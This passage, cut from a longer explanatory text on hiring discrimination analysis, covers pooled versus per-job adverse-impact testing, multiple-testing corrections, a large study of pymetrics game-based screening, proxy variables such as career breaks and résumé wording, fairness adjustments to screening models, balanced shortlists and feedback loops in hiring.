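Job A has a large and statistically significant gap, but the pooled figures show no problem. Minority applicants did well overall because two thirds of them applied for the job with the higher selection rate. That overall result does not help the 65 who were rejected for Job A.

Pooling data across years can also create a gap that doesn't exist within any single year. In another example from Mitratech, men and women pass a test at the same rate each year, 50% in 2017 and 20% in 2018. But 400 men and 100 women take the easier test in 2017, while 100 of each take the harder one in 2018. Over both years, 44% of men and 35% of women pass. The ratio is just below 0.8 and z is about 2.2, so the employer would fail both the four-fifths rule and the significance test without having treated men and women differently in either year.

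In the extreme case, known as Simpson's paradox, one group does better in every job but worse overall. Thomas (2009) cites an estimate that this happens by chance in about one in 60 randomly chosen scenarios. That estimate covers only full reversals, and partial masking, like that in Jobs A and B, can occur without one.

An employer that needs one figure for several jobs can use the Mantel-Haenszel test, which compares applicants within each job and then combines the results. For each job, the analyst calculates how many minority applicants the employer would have selected at that job's overall rate. In Job A this is 47, but the employer selected 35. In Job B it is about 123, and the employer selected 124. The total shortfall is about 11 people, and z is about 1.8. In Mitratech's example, the shortfall is zero in both years, so the false alarm disappears. Mitratech advises against combining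 events when a group does worse in some and better in others, so the employer should report Jobs A and B separately.

This analysis is possible only if the employer has recorded which job each person wanted. Mitratech's *Why It Pays to Collect Data Beyond What OFCCP Requires* illustrates this with a two-job example in which an apparent shortfall becomes a slightly higher hiring rate for women once the analyst properly counts the women available for each job.

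### Testing many jobs at once

Testing each job separately can also produce false alarms. Each test has a 5% chance of one, so an employer that tests 100 jobs should expect about five significant results even if it treats everyone identically. Using the most selected of several groups as the benchmark makes false alarms even more likely, because that group's selection rate may be high partly by chance.

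The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the share of false alarms among flagged results. The analyst ranks the tests by p-value (the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance), smallest first. With ten tests and a 5% limit, the cutoff is 0.005 for the first p-value, 0.010 for the second, and so on up to 0.050 for the tenth. The analyst flags the last result in the list that meets its cutoff, along with every result above it.

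Job A has a p-value of about 0.007. If it were the only suspicious result among ten jobs, the analyst would not flag it, because its p-value is above the limit of 0.005. If a second job had a p-value of 0.009, which is below the second limit of 0.010, the analyst would flag both, because several suspicious results are stronger evidence than a single one in a long list.

The correction suits an employer or researcher who wants to know how widespread a problem is. It protects an employer less in court, because a plaintiff or agency can pick out the one job with a bad result.

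### Four million applications and one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence of how much pooling can conceal. It uses records of 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants with online games. Its agreement with the researchers gave pymetrics no power to veto or edit the findings.

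The games measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish between the game results of at least 50 current employees in the job and those of random people in its database. The model then gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average, it recommended 58% of applicants. Positions attracted an average of 2,404 applications, too many for people to read, so the researchers treated "do not recommend" as a rejection.

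Researchers from pymetrics pooled all the applications and found no differences large enough to prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues later did the same and got the same result. They then tested each position separately, excluding those with fewer than 30 applicants who had reported their race. A position counted as having adverse impact only if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

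| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 47 of 883 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 6 of 748 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 4 of 877 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

Without the correction, 136 positions (17.6%) would have shown adverse impact against Black applicants, rather than 10.6%. The affected 10.6% attracted many applicants, so they accounted for a quarter of applications from Black applicants, and 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one. Grouping positions by occupation hid almost all of the adverse impact. In sales jobs, for example, the average ratio for Black applicants was 0.94.

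The researchers also calculated how many more applications the software would have recommended if each group had matched the most selected group in the affected positions. The shortfall was 29,320 Asian applications and 11,513 Black ones. As a share of all the group's applications, the shortfall was 3.7% for Asian applicants and 7.4% for Black applicants. HR Dive reported that Asian candidates had the largest shortfall, which is true of the raw numbers, but many more Asian people applied.

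Results by sex alone were much better, with 17 positions showing adverse impact against women and one against men. When Black women were compared with other combinations of race and sex, the positions showing adverse impact against them received 44% of applications. The guidelines don't require employers to compare such subgroups, on the assumption that a test with no impact by race or sex is unlikely to have an impact on a subgroup. Comparing subgroups does have drawbacks, since the groups are smaller and more of them could serve as the benchmark.

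The gaps appeared even though pymetrics aimed to debias every model it built. An earlier study, which the company funded, found that the seven models inspected had been built under constraints designed to avoid adverse impact. The games contain no names, schools or other obvious signs of race. Bommasani and colleagues couldn't see how the models were developed and can't explain what went wrong. One possibility is that applicants for a particular job differed from the people on whom pymetrics had tested its model. If so, a check before launch is not enough, and an employer has to keep measuring the results among its own applicants.

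Harver, the new owner of pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment (*Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, 2026). Pooled analysis shows whether the vendor's products recommend one group less often in total. But an applicant seeks a particular job, and the guidelines apply to each job. The researchers note that official guidance on New York City's audit law appears to point auditors towards the pooled method. Its sample calculation seems to merge data from different positions and employers, so a vendor could pass its audit the same way pymetrics did.

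The researchers had no data on job performance, so they did not test whether the games predict who will do the work well. It is therefore unclear whether the employers could justify the gaps, or whether an equally good method would have produced smaller ones. The researchers also didn't know whom the employers hired. The data covers one vendor and an unusual type of assessment, so the findings may not apply well to software that reads résumés. The data is also international, with Indian and British applicants among the largest groups, so US law is used here more as a benchmark than as a rule that governed every decision.

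### Rejection from every job

When many employers use the same vendor to screen applicants, all of them may reject the same person. Applicants could play the pymetrics games only once in 330 days, and pymetrics reused their results for every application in that time. In 42 cases, different employers shared the same model, so an applicant rejected by one was certain to be rejected by the other.

Bommasani and colleagues found that 10% of people who applied to four positions were rejected from all four. Among those who applied to ten, 4% were rejected from all ten. The first figure is based on more than 35,000 people, but the second is based on only 522, about 21 of whom were rejected everywhere. The researchers compared these rates with those expected if each position had the same rejection rate but decisions at each position were independent. The actual rates were higher for every number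 of applications. As a rough guide, if four positions each independently rejected 42% of applicants, about 3% of people would be rejected from all four.

Bommasani and colleagues then ran the same comparison on data from a correspondence study, an experiment in which researchers send employers fictitious applications. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies between 2019 and 2021, varying details such as whether the name was distinctively Black. Bommasani and colleagues treated résumés with the same name and other key details as one applicant. This time, the share of applicants rejected everywhere closely matched the share expected if employers decided independently. They conclude that the excess in the pymetrics data may be distinctive to screening by a single vendor.

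The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues deliberately made their fictitious applicants about equally appealing, so employers had little reason to agree on who was weak. Real applicants differ in ability, and employers with no vendor in common would still turn down some of the same people. The rate of repeated rejection expected from independent decisions is therefore too low a baseline for real applicants. The shared models and reused scores must cause some of the repeated rejections, but the study can't show how many, because it has no separate measure of applicants' quality. The two datasets also differ because the experiment covered only entry-level jobs and counted calls from employers, which came for about a quarter of applications.

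In the same experiment, Kline and colleagues found that employers discriminated against applicants with distinctively Black names in 7% of positions, compared with the 10.6% of positions that showed adverse impact in the pymetrics data. The experiment held qualifications equal, so a gap in callbacks was evidence of unequal treatment, whereas an impact ratio doesn't adjust for any differences between applicants. The two figures therefore don't show that the software was worse than ordinary recruitment.

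Repeated rejection is avoidable in principle. The researchers had pymetrics run its models on a random sample of applicants, and got results for 939 people on 495 models. At least 52 models recommended each person. But people don't apply for every job, so the researchers also restricted each person to models that had assessed similar applicants. A person then needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with ten if decisions were independent.

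### When race or sex is missing

All these calculations require data on who belongs to which group. In the pymetrics data, 60% of applicants had no recorded race and 52% had no recorded sex, partly because some employers did not let the company ask. Bommasani and colleagues used only what applicants had reported. They expect this to understate the total number of affected applicants, because it leaves out those who gave no answer and positions with few answers. The ratios could be too high or too low if people who answered did better or worse than others in their group.

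Asking applicants about their demographic characteristics is still the best method. The employer can use a voluntary form, separate from the application, and keep the answers away from anyone who makes hiring decisions. It should record the response rate for each job. It can also check whether applicants who left the form blank were selected at a different rate from everyone else. To see whether the missing answers could change the result, it can recalculate the impact ratio under favourable and unfavourable assumptions about them.

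Under the guidelines, federal agencies may infer adverse impact from an employer's failure to keep records of impact if the employer also employs fewer people from a group than the labour market would suggest. The workforce reports that the EEOC proposes to end could not replace those records, because they count employees and not applicants.

Some analysts infer race from names and addresses. A common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts with census figures on the racial make-up of people with each surname and adjusts them for where the person lives. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and Black people are four times as likely as white people to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The odds that the applicant is Black are 40 × 4 to 60, or 160 to 60, which is a probability of 73%. Sex is usually easier to infer. Analysts use first names,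 but many are ambiguous and the method can't identify non-binary applicants.

Mistakes in these guesses tend to shrink the measured gap. In Job A, for example, an employer that had to guess who belongs to the minority might label 70 of the 100 minority applicants correctly, mistake the other 30 for majority applicants, and mistake 30 majority applicants for minority ones. If these mistakes are unrelated to who was selected, the apparent selection rates are 48.9% for the majority and 39.5% for the minority. The impact ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.81 and z falls to about 1.7, so Job A now passes both tests even though the same people were selected.

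Mistakes can also be uneven. The method most easily identifies Black applicants who live in mostly Black neighbourhoods, and tends to misclassify those who live elsewhere. If those living elsewhere have better job prospects, perhaps because of better schools, the method will count successful Black applicants as white and exaggerate the gap between Black and white applicants. Surnames that people take on marriage also cause errors, and national census figures may not describe the people who apply for a specialised job.

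Analysts can reduce the problem by using the probabilities as weights, so that the applicant above counts as 73% Black and 27% white, instead of assigning everyone to the most likely group. Weighting still understates the gap if employers favour white applicants over Black applicants with similar names and addresses. The best check is to run the method on applicants who have reported their race and compare the inferred impact ratio with the true one, although these applicants may differ from those who didn't report it. The estimates are suitable only for comparing groups, not for recording an individual's race, and especially not for deciding whether to hire her.

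## Finding proxy variables and adjusting a screening model

An employer that finds adverse impact in a job like Job A next has to find the cause. If a model screened the applicants, the cause may lie in its inputs (the facts it uses about each applicant) or in its label (the past outcome it was trained to predict). Both can be proxy variables. An input such as a career break can stand in for sex, and a label such as a manager's rating can stand in for good work.

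### Training a screening model

A developer typically goes through six steps:

1. Gather past applications and records of what happened to them.
2. Choose the label, such as whether the applicant got an interview.
3. Turn each application into inputs, such as years of experience or the words of the résumé.
4. Set some applications aside. A common split is 80% for training, 10% for choosing settings and 10% for a final test.
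5. Fit the model. The computer adjusts the weight on each input until the predictions match the training labels as closely as possible.
6. Score the test applications, check the accuracy and choose a cut-off above which applicants go through.

A common measure of accuracy is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". For a model that predicts who gets an interview, it is the probability that a randomly chosen applicant who got an interview scores higher than a randomly chosen applicant who didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

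A screening model can be built without data on sex or race, but fitting it gives weight to any input that helps predict the label, including one that helps only because past decisions favoured one group.

### Inputs that reveal group

Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a job, and the employer rejects anyone who has had a career break. The employer doesn't use applicants' sex in the decision and may not have recorded it. If 30% of the women and 5% of the men have had a break, 70% of women and 95% of men pass. The impact ratio is 0.70/0.95, or 0.74, which fails the four-fifths rule. A model can learn a similar rule without anyone writing it down if the employer rarely hired people with career breaks in the past.

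Postcodes can reveal ethnicity in the same way. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) describes how an employer could hide deliberate ethnic discrimination by selecting on postcode, but considers accidental discrimination by proxy more common. Hobbies and wording can reveal sex. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, studied 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight US technology firms. The words that most strongly suggested a man included "eagle", "scout" and "aggressively", while those that suggested a woman included "ballet" and "collaboratively". A combination of inputs can also reveal a person's group, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives browsing history as an example.

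### The Amazon recruiting tool

Amazon's abandoned résumé-screening tool is the best-known case of input proxies. Dastin (2018) reported its history in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, citing five anonymous people familiar with the project.

Starting in 2014, an Amazon team in Edinburgh built 500 models for particular jobs and locations. They trained the models on résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. The models recognised about 50,000 terms and gave each applicant between one and five stars. Skills that most IT applicants had, such as the ability to write computer code, had little effect on the score. Verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured", raised it. The word "women's" or a degree from either of two women's colleges lowered it.

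By 2015 Amazon had realised that the scores for technical jobs were not neutral between men and women. It edited the models to ignore the terms it had found, but other terms could still have the same effect. It disbanded the team by the start of 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the tool recommended unqualified people and its results were close to random.

Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Dastin's account gives no selection rates, so outsiders cannot tell how large the gap was or whether any woman lost a job because of it.

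### Labels that stand in badly for merit

Employers want to know who will do the job well, but they have no direct measure of that for most applicants. They train models on substitutes:

- **Past hiring decisions** are plentiful. LinkedIn trains its recommendation algorithm on recruiters' decisions because it can't see how people perform once hired, according to Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*. Such a model predicts whom recruiters will like.
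- **Manager ratings** are closer to performance, but they record an opinion, which may be biased, and they exist only for people the employer hired.
- **Tenure**, or how long someone stays, is easy to measure. Xiao (2025), in *Secondary Bounded Rationality*, points out that women have higher turnover on average, so a model that favours people likely to stay can put them at a disadvantage. If women left because the employer didn't promote them, the model penalises new female applicants for the employer's own failing.

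A bad label is harder to detect than a bad input. Suppose 100 men and 100 women were all capable of a job, and recruiters chose 40 of the men and 20 of the women. A model that predicted those choices perfectly would have an impact ratio of 0.50 but would be 100% accurate for both sexes. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a model for choosing management trainees that is 100% accurate for non-binary employees because the employer had never recorded a non-binary trainee and the model predicted that none would be chosen.

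An employer can check a label only by comparing it with another measure. For example, it might compare managers' ratings with sales, error rates or work sample results. If women with the same sales as men get lower ratings, the ratings are a poor label for sales ability.

### Predicting group from the inputs

The most direct test for input proxies is to train a second model to predict sex or race from the same inputs. If it does no better than guessing, the inputs contain little information about that trait. In the earlier example, the career break alone predicts sex with an AUC of 0.63.

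Parasurama and Sedoc did this with résumés. They first matched 174,000 men with 174,000 women who had similar experience, degrees and skills, so that the model could not simply rely on men and women having different occupations. They then removed more and more of the obvious clues:

| Removed from the résumés | Type of model | AUC for predicting sex |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word counts | 0.85 |
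| Names and contact details | Word counts | 0.78 |
| Also gendered words, such as "waitress" | Word counts | 0.75 |
| Also hobbies | Word counts | 0.75 |
| The same as in the row above | BigBird | 0.82 |

BigBird, a neural network that uses word order and context, recovered much of what the deletions had hidden from the simpler model. An auditor who tests with a simple model can therefore conclude that résumés are anonymous when a more sophisticated screening model could still tell men from women.

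Language models that write résumés can add clues to a candidate's sex. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, combined each of 30 real, anonymous German job-seeker profiles with 40 names, half of them male and half female. Language models wrote a résumé for each combination, so the men and women had identical qualifications. The researchers then removed the names and made gendered job titles neutral. A simple classifier could still predict whether the removed name was male or female, with an AUC of 0.90 for résumés by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and 0.92 for those by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The main clue was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more often for women. The classifier did little better than chance at predicting whether the name was German or Turkish.

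Leininger and colleagues caution that a recoverable clue is not evidence of biased hiring. Something must also lead a screening model to use the clue, such as a label that favours men. Both language models are fairly old and small, and newer ones may select different words.

An average like the AUC can miss an input that reveals group membership for only a few people. In the example, career breaks have a correlation of 0.33 with sex, but 86% of the people who have had one are women. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes judging each input by its most revealing value, measured by how many times more common that value is inside the group than outside it. In the example, 30% of women and 5% of men have had a career break, so the ratio is 6.

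Sharma uses this ratio because the share of women among people with breaks depends on who applies. If B is the ratio and π is women's share of applicants, their share among people with breaks is:

Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

With B = 6, the formula gives 86% when half the applicants are women but only 60% when a fifth are. If an employer investigated only input values with, say, at least 80% of the applicants who share them being of one sex, it would catch the career break in the first pool and miss it in the second, although the break is equally revealing in both. The employer still has to decide how high a ratio is too high. Sharma, who works for the lending company Upstart, designed the test for credit decisions. The test examines one input at a time, so it can't detect combinations of inputs that together reveal an applicant's sex.

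### Removing inputs and comparing errors

Inputs that predict an applicant's group are possible proxies. To test whether the model relies on one, the developer can remove it, retrain the model and compare the results. If removing career breaks raises the impact ratio and barely changes accuracy, that input was adding little except information about sex. If accuracy falls sharply, the input may matter to the job, or the label may be biased in the same direction.

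Testing a model by removing one input at a time can give false reassurance when inputs overlap. If applicants report both their career breaks and the dates of each job, removing either input changes almost nothing, because the other contains the same information. The developer should also try removing related inputs together.

A third test compares errors by group. Suppose 60 of the 100 women and 60 of the 100 men in the example could do the job, and career breaks have nothing to do with ability. The employer wrongly rejects 18 of the capable women, or 30%, and three of the capable men, or 5%. Unlike an impact ratio, this comparison accounts for qualifications. But it requires reliable data on who could do the job, and employers rarely learn how the people they rejected would have performed.

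### Why deleting inputs often fails

Leaving the protected trait out of a model is called fairness through unawareness, and *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes it as generally insufficient. For example, the gender-blind promotion model that Anderson and colleagues built from Veterans Administration records still favoured men.

Blinding a model can even hurt the group it is meant to protect. Suppose an employer's past staff were 900 men and 100 women, with career breaks as common as before. Of the 45 men who had taken a break, nine did well in the job (20%), perhaps because many of them had been dismissed elsewhere. Of the 30 women who had taken one, 18 did well (60%), because most had been caring for children. A model without data on sex combines the two groups and gives everyone with a break a 36% chance of doing well (27 of 75). An employer that wants people with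 a better than even chance will therefore reject them all, including women who would probably have succeeded.

A model that used sex would accept those women, but it would treat a man and a woman with the same record differently, which is disparate treatment. The employer would do better to record whether an applicant's last job ended in dismissal, which accounts for the difference in the example without using sex.

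Deleting every input correlated with sex can also remove information that a screening model needs. Parasurama and Sedoc removed between 100 and 40,000 of the terms that most strongly predicted sex from résumés, and tested how well a separate screening model could still predict callbacks. They could reduce the AUC for sex to about 0.70 without making the callback predictions worse. After that, the callback predictions deteriorated, and by the time sex was almost impossible to predict (an AUC of 0.54), the screening model was useless. They didn't retrain the sex classifier after each deletion, so a new one might have predicted sex better from the remaining words. A screening model retrained on the shortened résumés might also have predicted callbacks better.

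Removing proxies makes screening worse because some of them are also qualifications. "Forklift" was among the words that most strongly suggested a man, and "receptionist" among those that suggested a woman. Deleting "forklift" from applications for a warehouse job would remove a skill the job needs. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) cites the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, who say that in data mining generally, withholding such variables often removes criteria with "demonstrable and justifiable relevance to the decision".

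An employer can check whether career breaks predict job performance or only act as a proxy for gender by comparing people of the same gender. If women and men with breaks perform as well as others of their gender, breaks don't help predict performance and the employer can drop that input. If people with breaks perform worse within both groups, dropping the input will reduce accuracy somewhat. A direct measure, such as a test of current skills, may then replace it.

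Another option is to keep the input but remove some of its detail. In Sharma's example, a lender uses the length of an applicant's credit history, which also reveals age. The lender could cap the figure so it no longer identifies the oldest applicants but still distinguishes people with little credit history. Similarly, an employer could count years of experience only up to the number the job requires. Sharma also describes an automated version, which learns a correction to the revealing input from the applicant's other data. In tests on synthetic and public datasets, the corrected input revealed less about group membership, and using it still gave better predictions than leaving the input out.

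### Five ways to adjust a model

If removing inputs is not enough, the employer can change the label, the training data, the fitting process, the cut-off or the shortlist. These methods differ in what they need to know about group and when they need to know it:

| Adjustment | Group information needed | Cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Change the label | None for training, but some for checking the results | Better labels usually cover fewer people, so predictions may be less certain |
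| Reweight the data | Group of each person in the training data | Predictions match past decisions less closely |
| Constrain training | Group of each person in the training data | At least as high as with group-specific thresholds, for the same selection rates |
| Group-specific thresholds | Group of each new applicant | The lowest possible for given selection rates |
| Balanced shortlist | Group of each new applicant | Depends on how far the cut-off falls and whom the manager then chooses |

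Changing the label is the only method that directly addresses a bad measure of merit. The other methods keep the label and try to offset its effects.

**Reweighting** makes some past records count more than others. The recruiters who chose 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women chose 30% overall, so they would have chosen about 30 of each if sex had made no difference. The developer gives each chosen woman a weight of 30/20, or 1.5, and each chosen man a weight of 30/40, or 0.75. Rejected women get 70/80, or 0.88, and rejected men 70/60, or 1.17. In the weighted data, men and women are chosen at the same rate, so sex alone no longer predicts who is chosen. This doesn't guarantee equal selection rates among new applicants, who may differ from the old ones.

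**Group-specific thresholds** leave the model unchanged and use a lower cut-off for one group. Suppose an employer has 60 places for 100 men and 100 women. The model gives 40 men and 20 women an 80% chance of doing well, 30 of each a 60% chance, and everyone else a 40% chance. With a single cut-off, the employer hires the 40 men and 20 women with an 80% chance and can expect 48 of them to do well. To equalise selection rates, it hires 30 men and 20 women from that group and ten women with a 60% chance. It can then expect 46 to do well, two fewer than with the single cut-off.

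Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, proved that setting a separate threshold for each group is at least as accurate as any other method with the same selection rates. Separate thresholds also preserve the ranking within each group. However, they require the employer to use each applicant's sex or race openly, and Title VII bans different cut-offs for these groups on employment tests.

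**Constrained training** tries to avoid that. The developer uses applicants' group membership while fitting the model, and penalises any version that produces a large gap between groups, but the finished model doesn't take group membership as an input. Lipton and colleagues use 2,000 invented applicants to show what can go wrong. In their data, past hiring depended only on work experience, which averaged about 11 years for men and about five for women. Women also tended to have longer hair. An ordinary model selected on experience and chose far more men than women. The constrained model nearly equalised selection rates by giving weight to hair length. It rejected some short-haired women whom the ordinary model would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men.

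*FlipTest* (2019) examines the same kind of data by comparing women with male counterparts and checking whether the model's decision changes. The women whom the constrained model disadvantaged had shorter hair and more work experience than the average woman. Equal selection rates hid the fact that the model rejected some of the best-qualified women. Few real employers record hair length, but a model could use hobbies and wording in the same way. The constraint also gives developers a reason to add inputs that predict sex but have nothing to do with the job.

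If the inputs fully reveal a person's group, a sufficiently flexible constrained model can do anything that a model using group directly can. Lipton and colleagues argue that it should then be just as legally suspect. They also note that constrained training resembles designing a fair test before anyone takes it, which *Ricci* permits, so its legal status is less clear than that of thresholds.

All the methods that use applicants' group become less reliable when the employer has to guess it. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that a model can be fair with respect to guessed groups and unfair with respect to the real ones. For example, suppose an employer guesses from first names that 100 applicants are women and 100 are men. In each set, the guesses are right for all 50 people with unambiguous names and for 30 of the 50 with ambiguous names. If the model selects the 50 supposed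 women with ambiguous names and the 50 supposed men with unambiguous ones, it selects half of each guessed group, but 30 of the 100 real women and 70 of the 100 real men.

The loss of accuracy also matters little if the label is wrong. In the reweighting example, all the applicants were equally capable, so selecting men and women at the same rate would make the model worse at predicting the recruiters' choices but no worse at finding capable people. Even with a good label, the loss may be small when many applicants are about equally strong. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, reports that Aminian, Manshadi and Niazadeh found minimal loss when they added diversity constraints to interviews and offers in simulations.

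### Why a balanced shortlist may not produce balanced hires

Some employers shortlist equal numbers of men and women and leave the final choice to a manager. Parasurama and Ipeirotis show that this can have little effect, even if the manager is unbiased and men and women are equally able.

Suppose 70 men and 30 women apply for ten posts. A shortlist of the 20 highest scorers would contain about 14 men and six women. To balance it, the employer takes the top ten men and the top ten women. This takes in the top third of the women but only the top seventh of the men, so the women on the list have lower scores on average. If the manager judges candidates exactly as the algorithm does, she hires about seven men and three women, the same as without the balanced shortlist. If her judgements are unrelated to the algorithm's, she hires about five men and five women.

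Real cases fall between these extremes. The more closely the algorithm's scores correlate with the manager's, the less effect a balanced shortlist has. Someone who saw only the drop from 50% of the shortlist to 30% of hires might wrongly blame the manager.

To estimate the effect, *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* uses records of 799,000 applicants for 3,608 jobs at eight US technology companies. The average job attracted 233 applicants, of whom about 36 passed the first screen, seven passed the first interview and two received offers. The records contain decisions but no scores, so Parasurama and Ipeirotis trained one model to predict recruiters' screening decisions (AUC 0.83) and another to predict managers' interview decisions (AUC 0.68). Managers had interviewed only shortlisted people, so the researchers gave more weight to interviewees who were unlikely to make the shortlist.

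The two sets of predicted scores had an average correlation of 0.43. The researchers then calculated what a balanced shortlist would do in jobs where women were a minority of applicants. Finalists are the people who pass the first interview:

| Type of job | Correlation between scores | Women among applicants | Women among finalists after a balanced shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and technical | 0.45 | 23% | 36% |
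| Finance and accounting | 0.49 | 35% | 45% |
| Legal and PR | 0.35 | 35% | 44% |
| Customer service | 0.44 | 38% | 47% |
| All jobs | 0.43 | 31% | 41% |

On average, a balanced shortlist achieved about half the increase needed for equal numbers of finalists. The last column contains estimates from the researchers' theoretical model. The researchers did not observe any company adopting balanced shortlists, and they assumed that later interviews would not change the proportions.

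Parasurama and Ipeirotis emphasise that technical jobs tend to have higher correlations, which makes balanced shortlists less effective where women are scarcest. The averages in the table give this explanation little support. Finance had a much higher correlation than legal and PR jobs, but the same share of female applicants and almost the same result. Engineering's correlation was close to average, so its poor result probably has more to do with how few women applied. Across 254 individual jobs, the researchers also found fewer female finalists where correlations were higher. But they calculated the number of finalists from a theory in which higher correlation has that effect, so this is not an independent test.

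### Choosing people the manager might overlook

Their remedy is a shortlist that complements the manager's judgement. The employer trains the usual screening model and a second model that predicts the manager's scores. It then shortlists equal numbers of men and women with high screening scores, choosing them so that the men's and women's predicted manager scores are as similar as possible. The women on the list are about as likely to appeal to the manager as the men.

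Parasurama and Ipeirotis compared seven screening methods in simulations using real applicants' predicted scores. The complementary shortlist produced the highest share of women among those hired, ahead of an ordinary balanced shortlist. Of three common fairness constraints, equalising selection rates slightly reduced women's share, because recruiters at these companies had been shortlisting women at a higher rate than men. The other two, which constrained error rates, had little effect because the model's errors were already similar for both sexes.

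The complementary shortlist appeared to reduce the quality of hires only slightly, but the researchers had no data on job performance, so they generated artificial quality scores and assumed how well the algorithm and the manager could predict them. The result for women's share is more firmly based on real applications, but it still depends on simulated managers who choose the highest scorers. The researchers acknowledge that real managers may react to a balanced shortlist by doubting the women on it. Managers may also resist a tool designed to differ from them. Shortlists balanced by sex are also legally contested in the United States.

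The theory also matters for choosing a label, because two equally accurate judges provide more information if they make different mistakes. An algorithm trained on the manager's past decisions mostly reproduces her opinion, so it adds little new information about the candidates and makes a balanced shortlist less effective. Training on job performance should produce better predictions, but they might still resemble the manager's opinion. The researchers therefore suggest training a model to predict performance well and the manager's opinion badly. With only about two offers for every 233 applicants, few employers have enough performance records to do this.

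An employer can apply part of this advice without considering anyone's sex. If two vendors' tools predict performance equally well, it can buy the one that agrees less with its managers. In the researchers' model, this improves the quality of hires but doesn't change women's share of them unless the employer also balances the shortlist.

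## Preventing feedback loops

An employer sees how well people do a job only if it hires them, so it has no outcomes for the applicants it rejected. This is called the selective labels problem, and it limits how much an employer can correct a screening model by retraining it on new results. If the model wrongly rejects most of a group, few new results will reveal the mistake. The adjustments in the previous section can't supply the missing outcomes because they only rework records the employer already has.

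### How four hires can shut out a group

Suppose a job attracts applicants from two groups, and half the people in each would succeed at it. The employer has hired 400 people from group A, of whom 200 succeeded, and four from group B, of whom one succeeded. Bad luck could easily explain group B's record, because four hires who each had a 50% chance of succeeding would produce one success or none 31% of the time.

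A model might estimate each group's success rate by starting from a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely before there are any results. The estimate is then the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of hires plus two. Group A, with 200 successes in 400 hires, gets 201/402, or 0.50, and group B, with 1 success in 4 hires, gets 2/6, or 0.33. An employer that always hires from the group with the higher estimate now hires only from group A. Half of those hires succeed, so group A's estimate stays near 0.50. Group B's estimate stays at 0.33 because the employer never hires from it again.

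An overestimate tends to correct itself. If three of the four had succeeded, the estimate for group B would have been 0.67. The employer would then have hired more people from group B, and the estimate would have fallen towards 0.50 as their results came in. In *Experience-Based Discrimination*, Lepage (2024) built a model of hiring around this asymmetry and found support for its main predictions in an experimental labour market. In such a model, employers who start out without prejudice can end up discriminating persistently.

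An underestimated group has some chance to recover because real applicants differ in more than their group. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) models firms that hire one after another, share their results and predict skill with a separate formula for each group. The groups are equally skilled. If one candidate from each group applies for every post, firms usually stop underestimating the minority, because they sometimes hire the minority candidate when the majority candidate is weak. If majority candidates are much more numerous, at least one nearly always looks better than the minority candidate. Komiyama and Noda proved that firms may then never hire from the minority again. Over 1,000 hires, ten majority candidates for each minority candidate are enough to create a substantial risk of this.

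Feedback loops can occur even if the model leaves out demographic group, because they can occur with any characteristic that is rare among past hires, such as a degree from an unfamiliar college.

### Managers who judge a group by their first hire

Managers can get into this loop without software. Benson and Lepage (2025), in *Learning to Discriminate on the Job*, studied 7,615 new department managers at a large US retailer, who hired 138,000 Black and white workers between 2009 and 2016. They counted a hire as a bad experience for the manager if the worker quit or lost the job within three months, which happened with 21% of Black hires and 19% of white hires.

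After a bad first experience with Black hires, managers reduced the Black share of their hires by about 14% over the next three hiring rounds and 5% over the three after that. Bad experiences with white hires had no comparable effect. Benson and Lepage estimate that first experiences alone cut later Black hiring by 7.3%, or about 1,000 hires a year across the company.

The pattern does not appear to come from managers who were prejudiced from the start and treated Black workers badly. Such managers should also have taken longer to hire their first Black worker and kept losing Black hires quickly, but Benson and Lepage found neither. After a bad experience, managers' later Black hires were less likely to leave early, which suggests that the managers had started to demand more of Black applicants. Benson and Lepage did not measure managers' beliefs directly, and they treated early departure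 as a sign of a poor hire.

Managers did not appear to respond to the experiences of others in the same store. This is a good argument for workforce analytics, since a model trained on the whole company's records would draw on thousands of Black hires, while a new manager may have hired only one or two.

### When applicants give up or managers expect little

Two other feedback loops can look similar in an employer's records but need different remedies.

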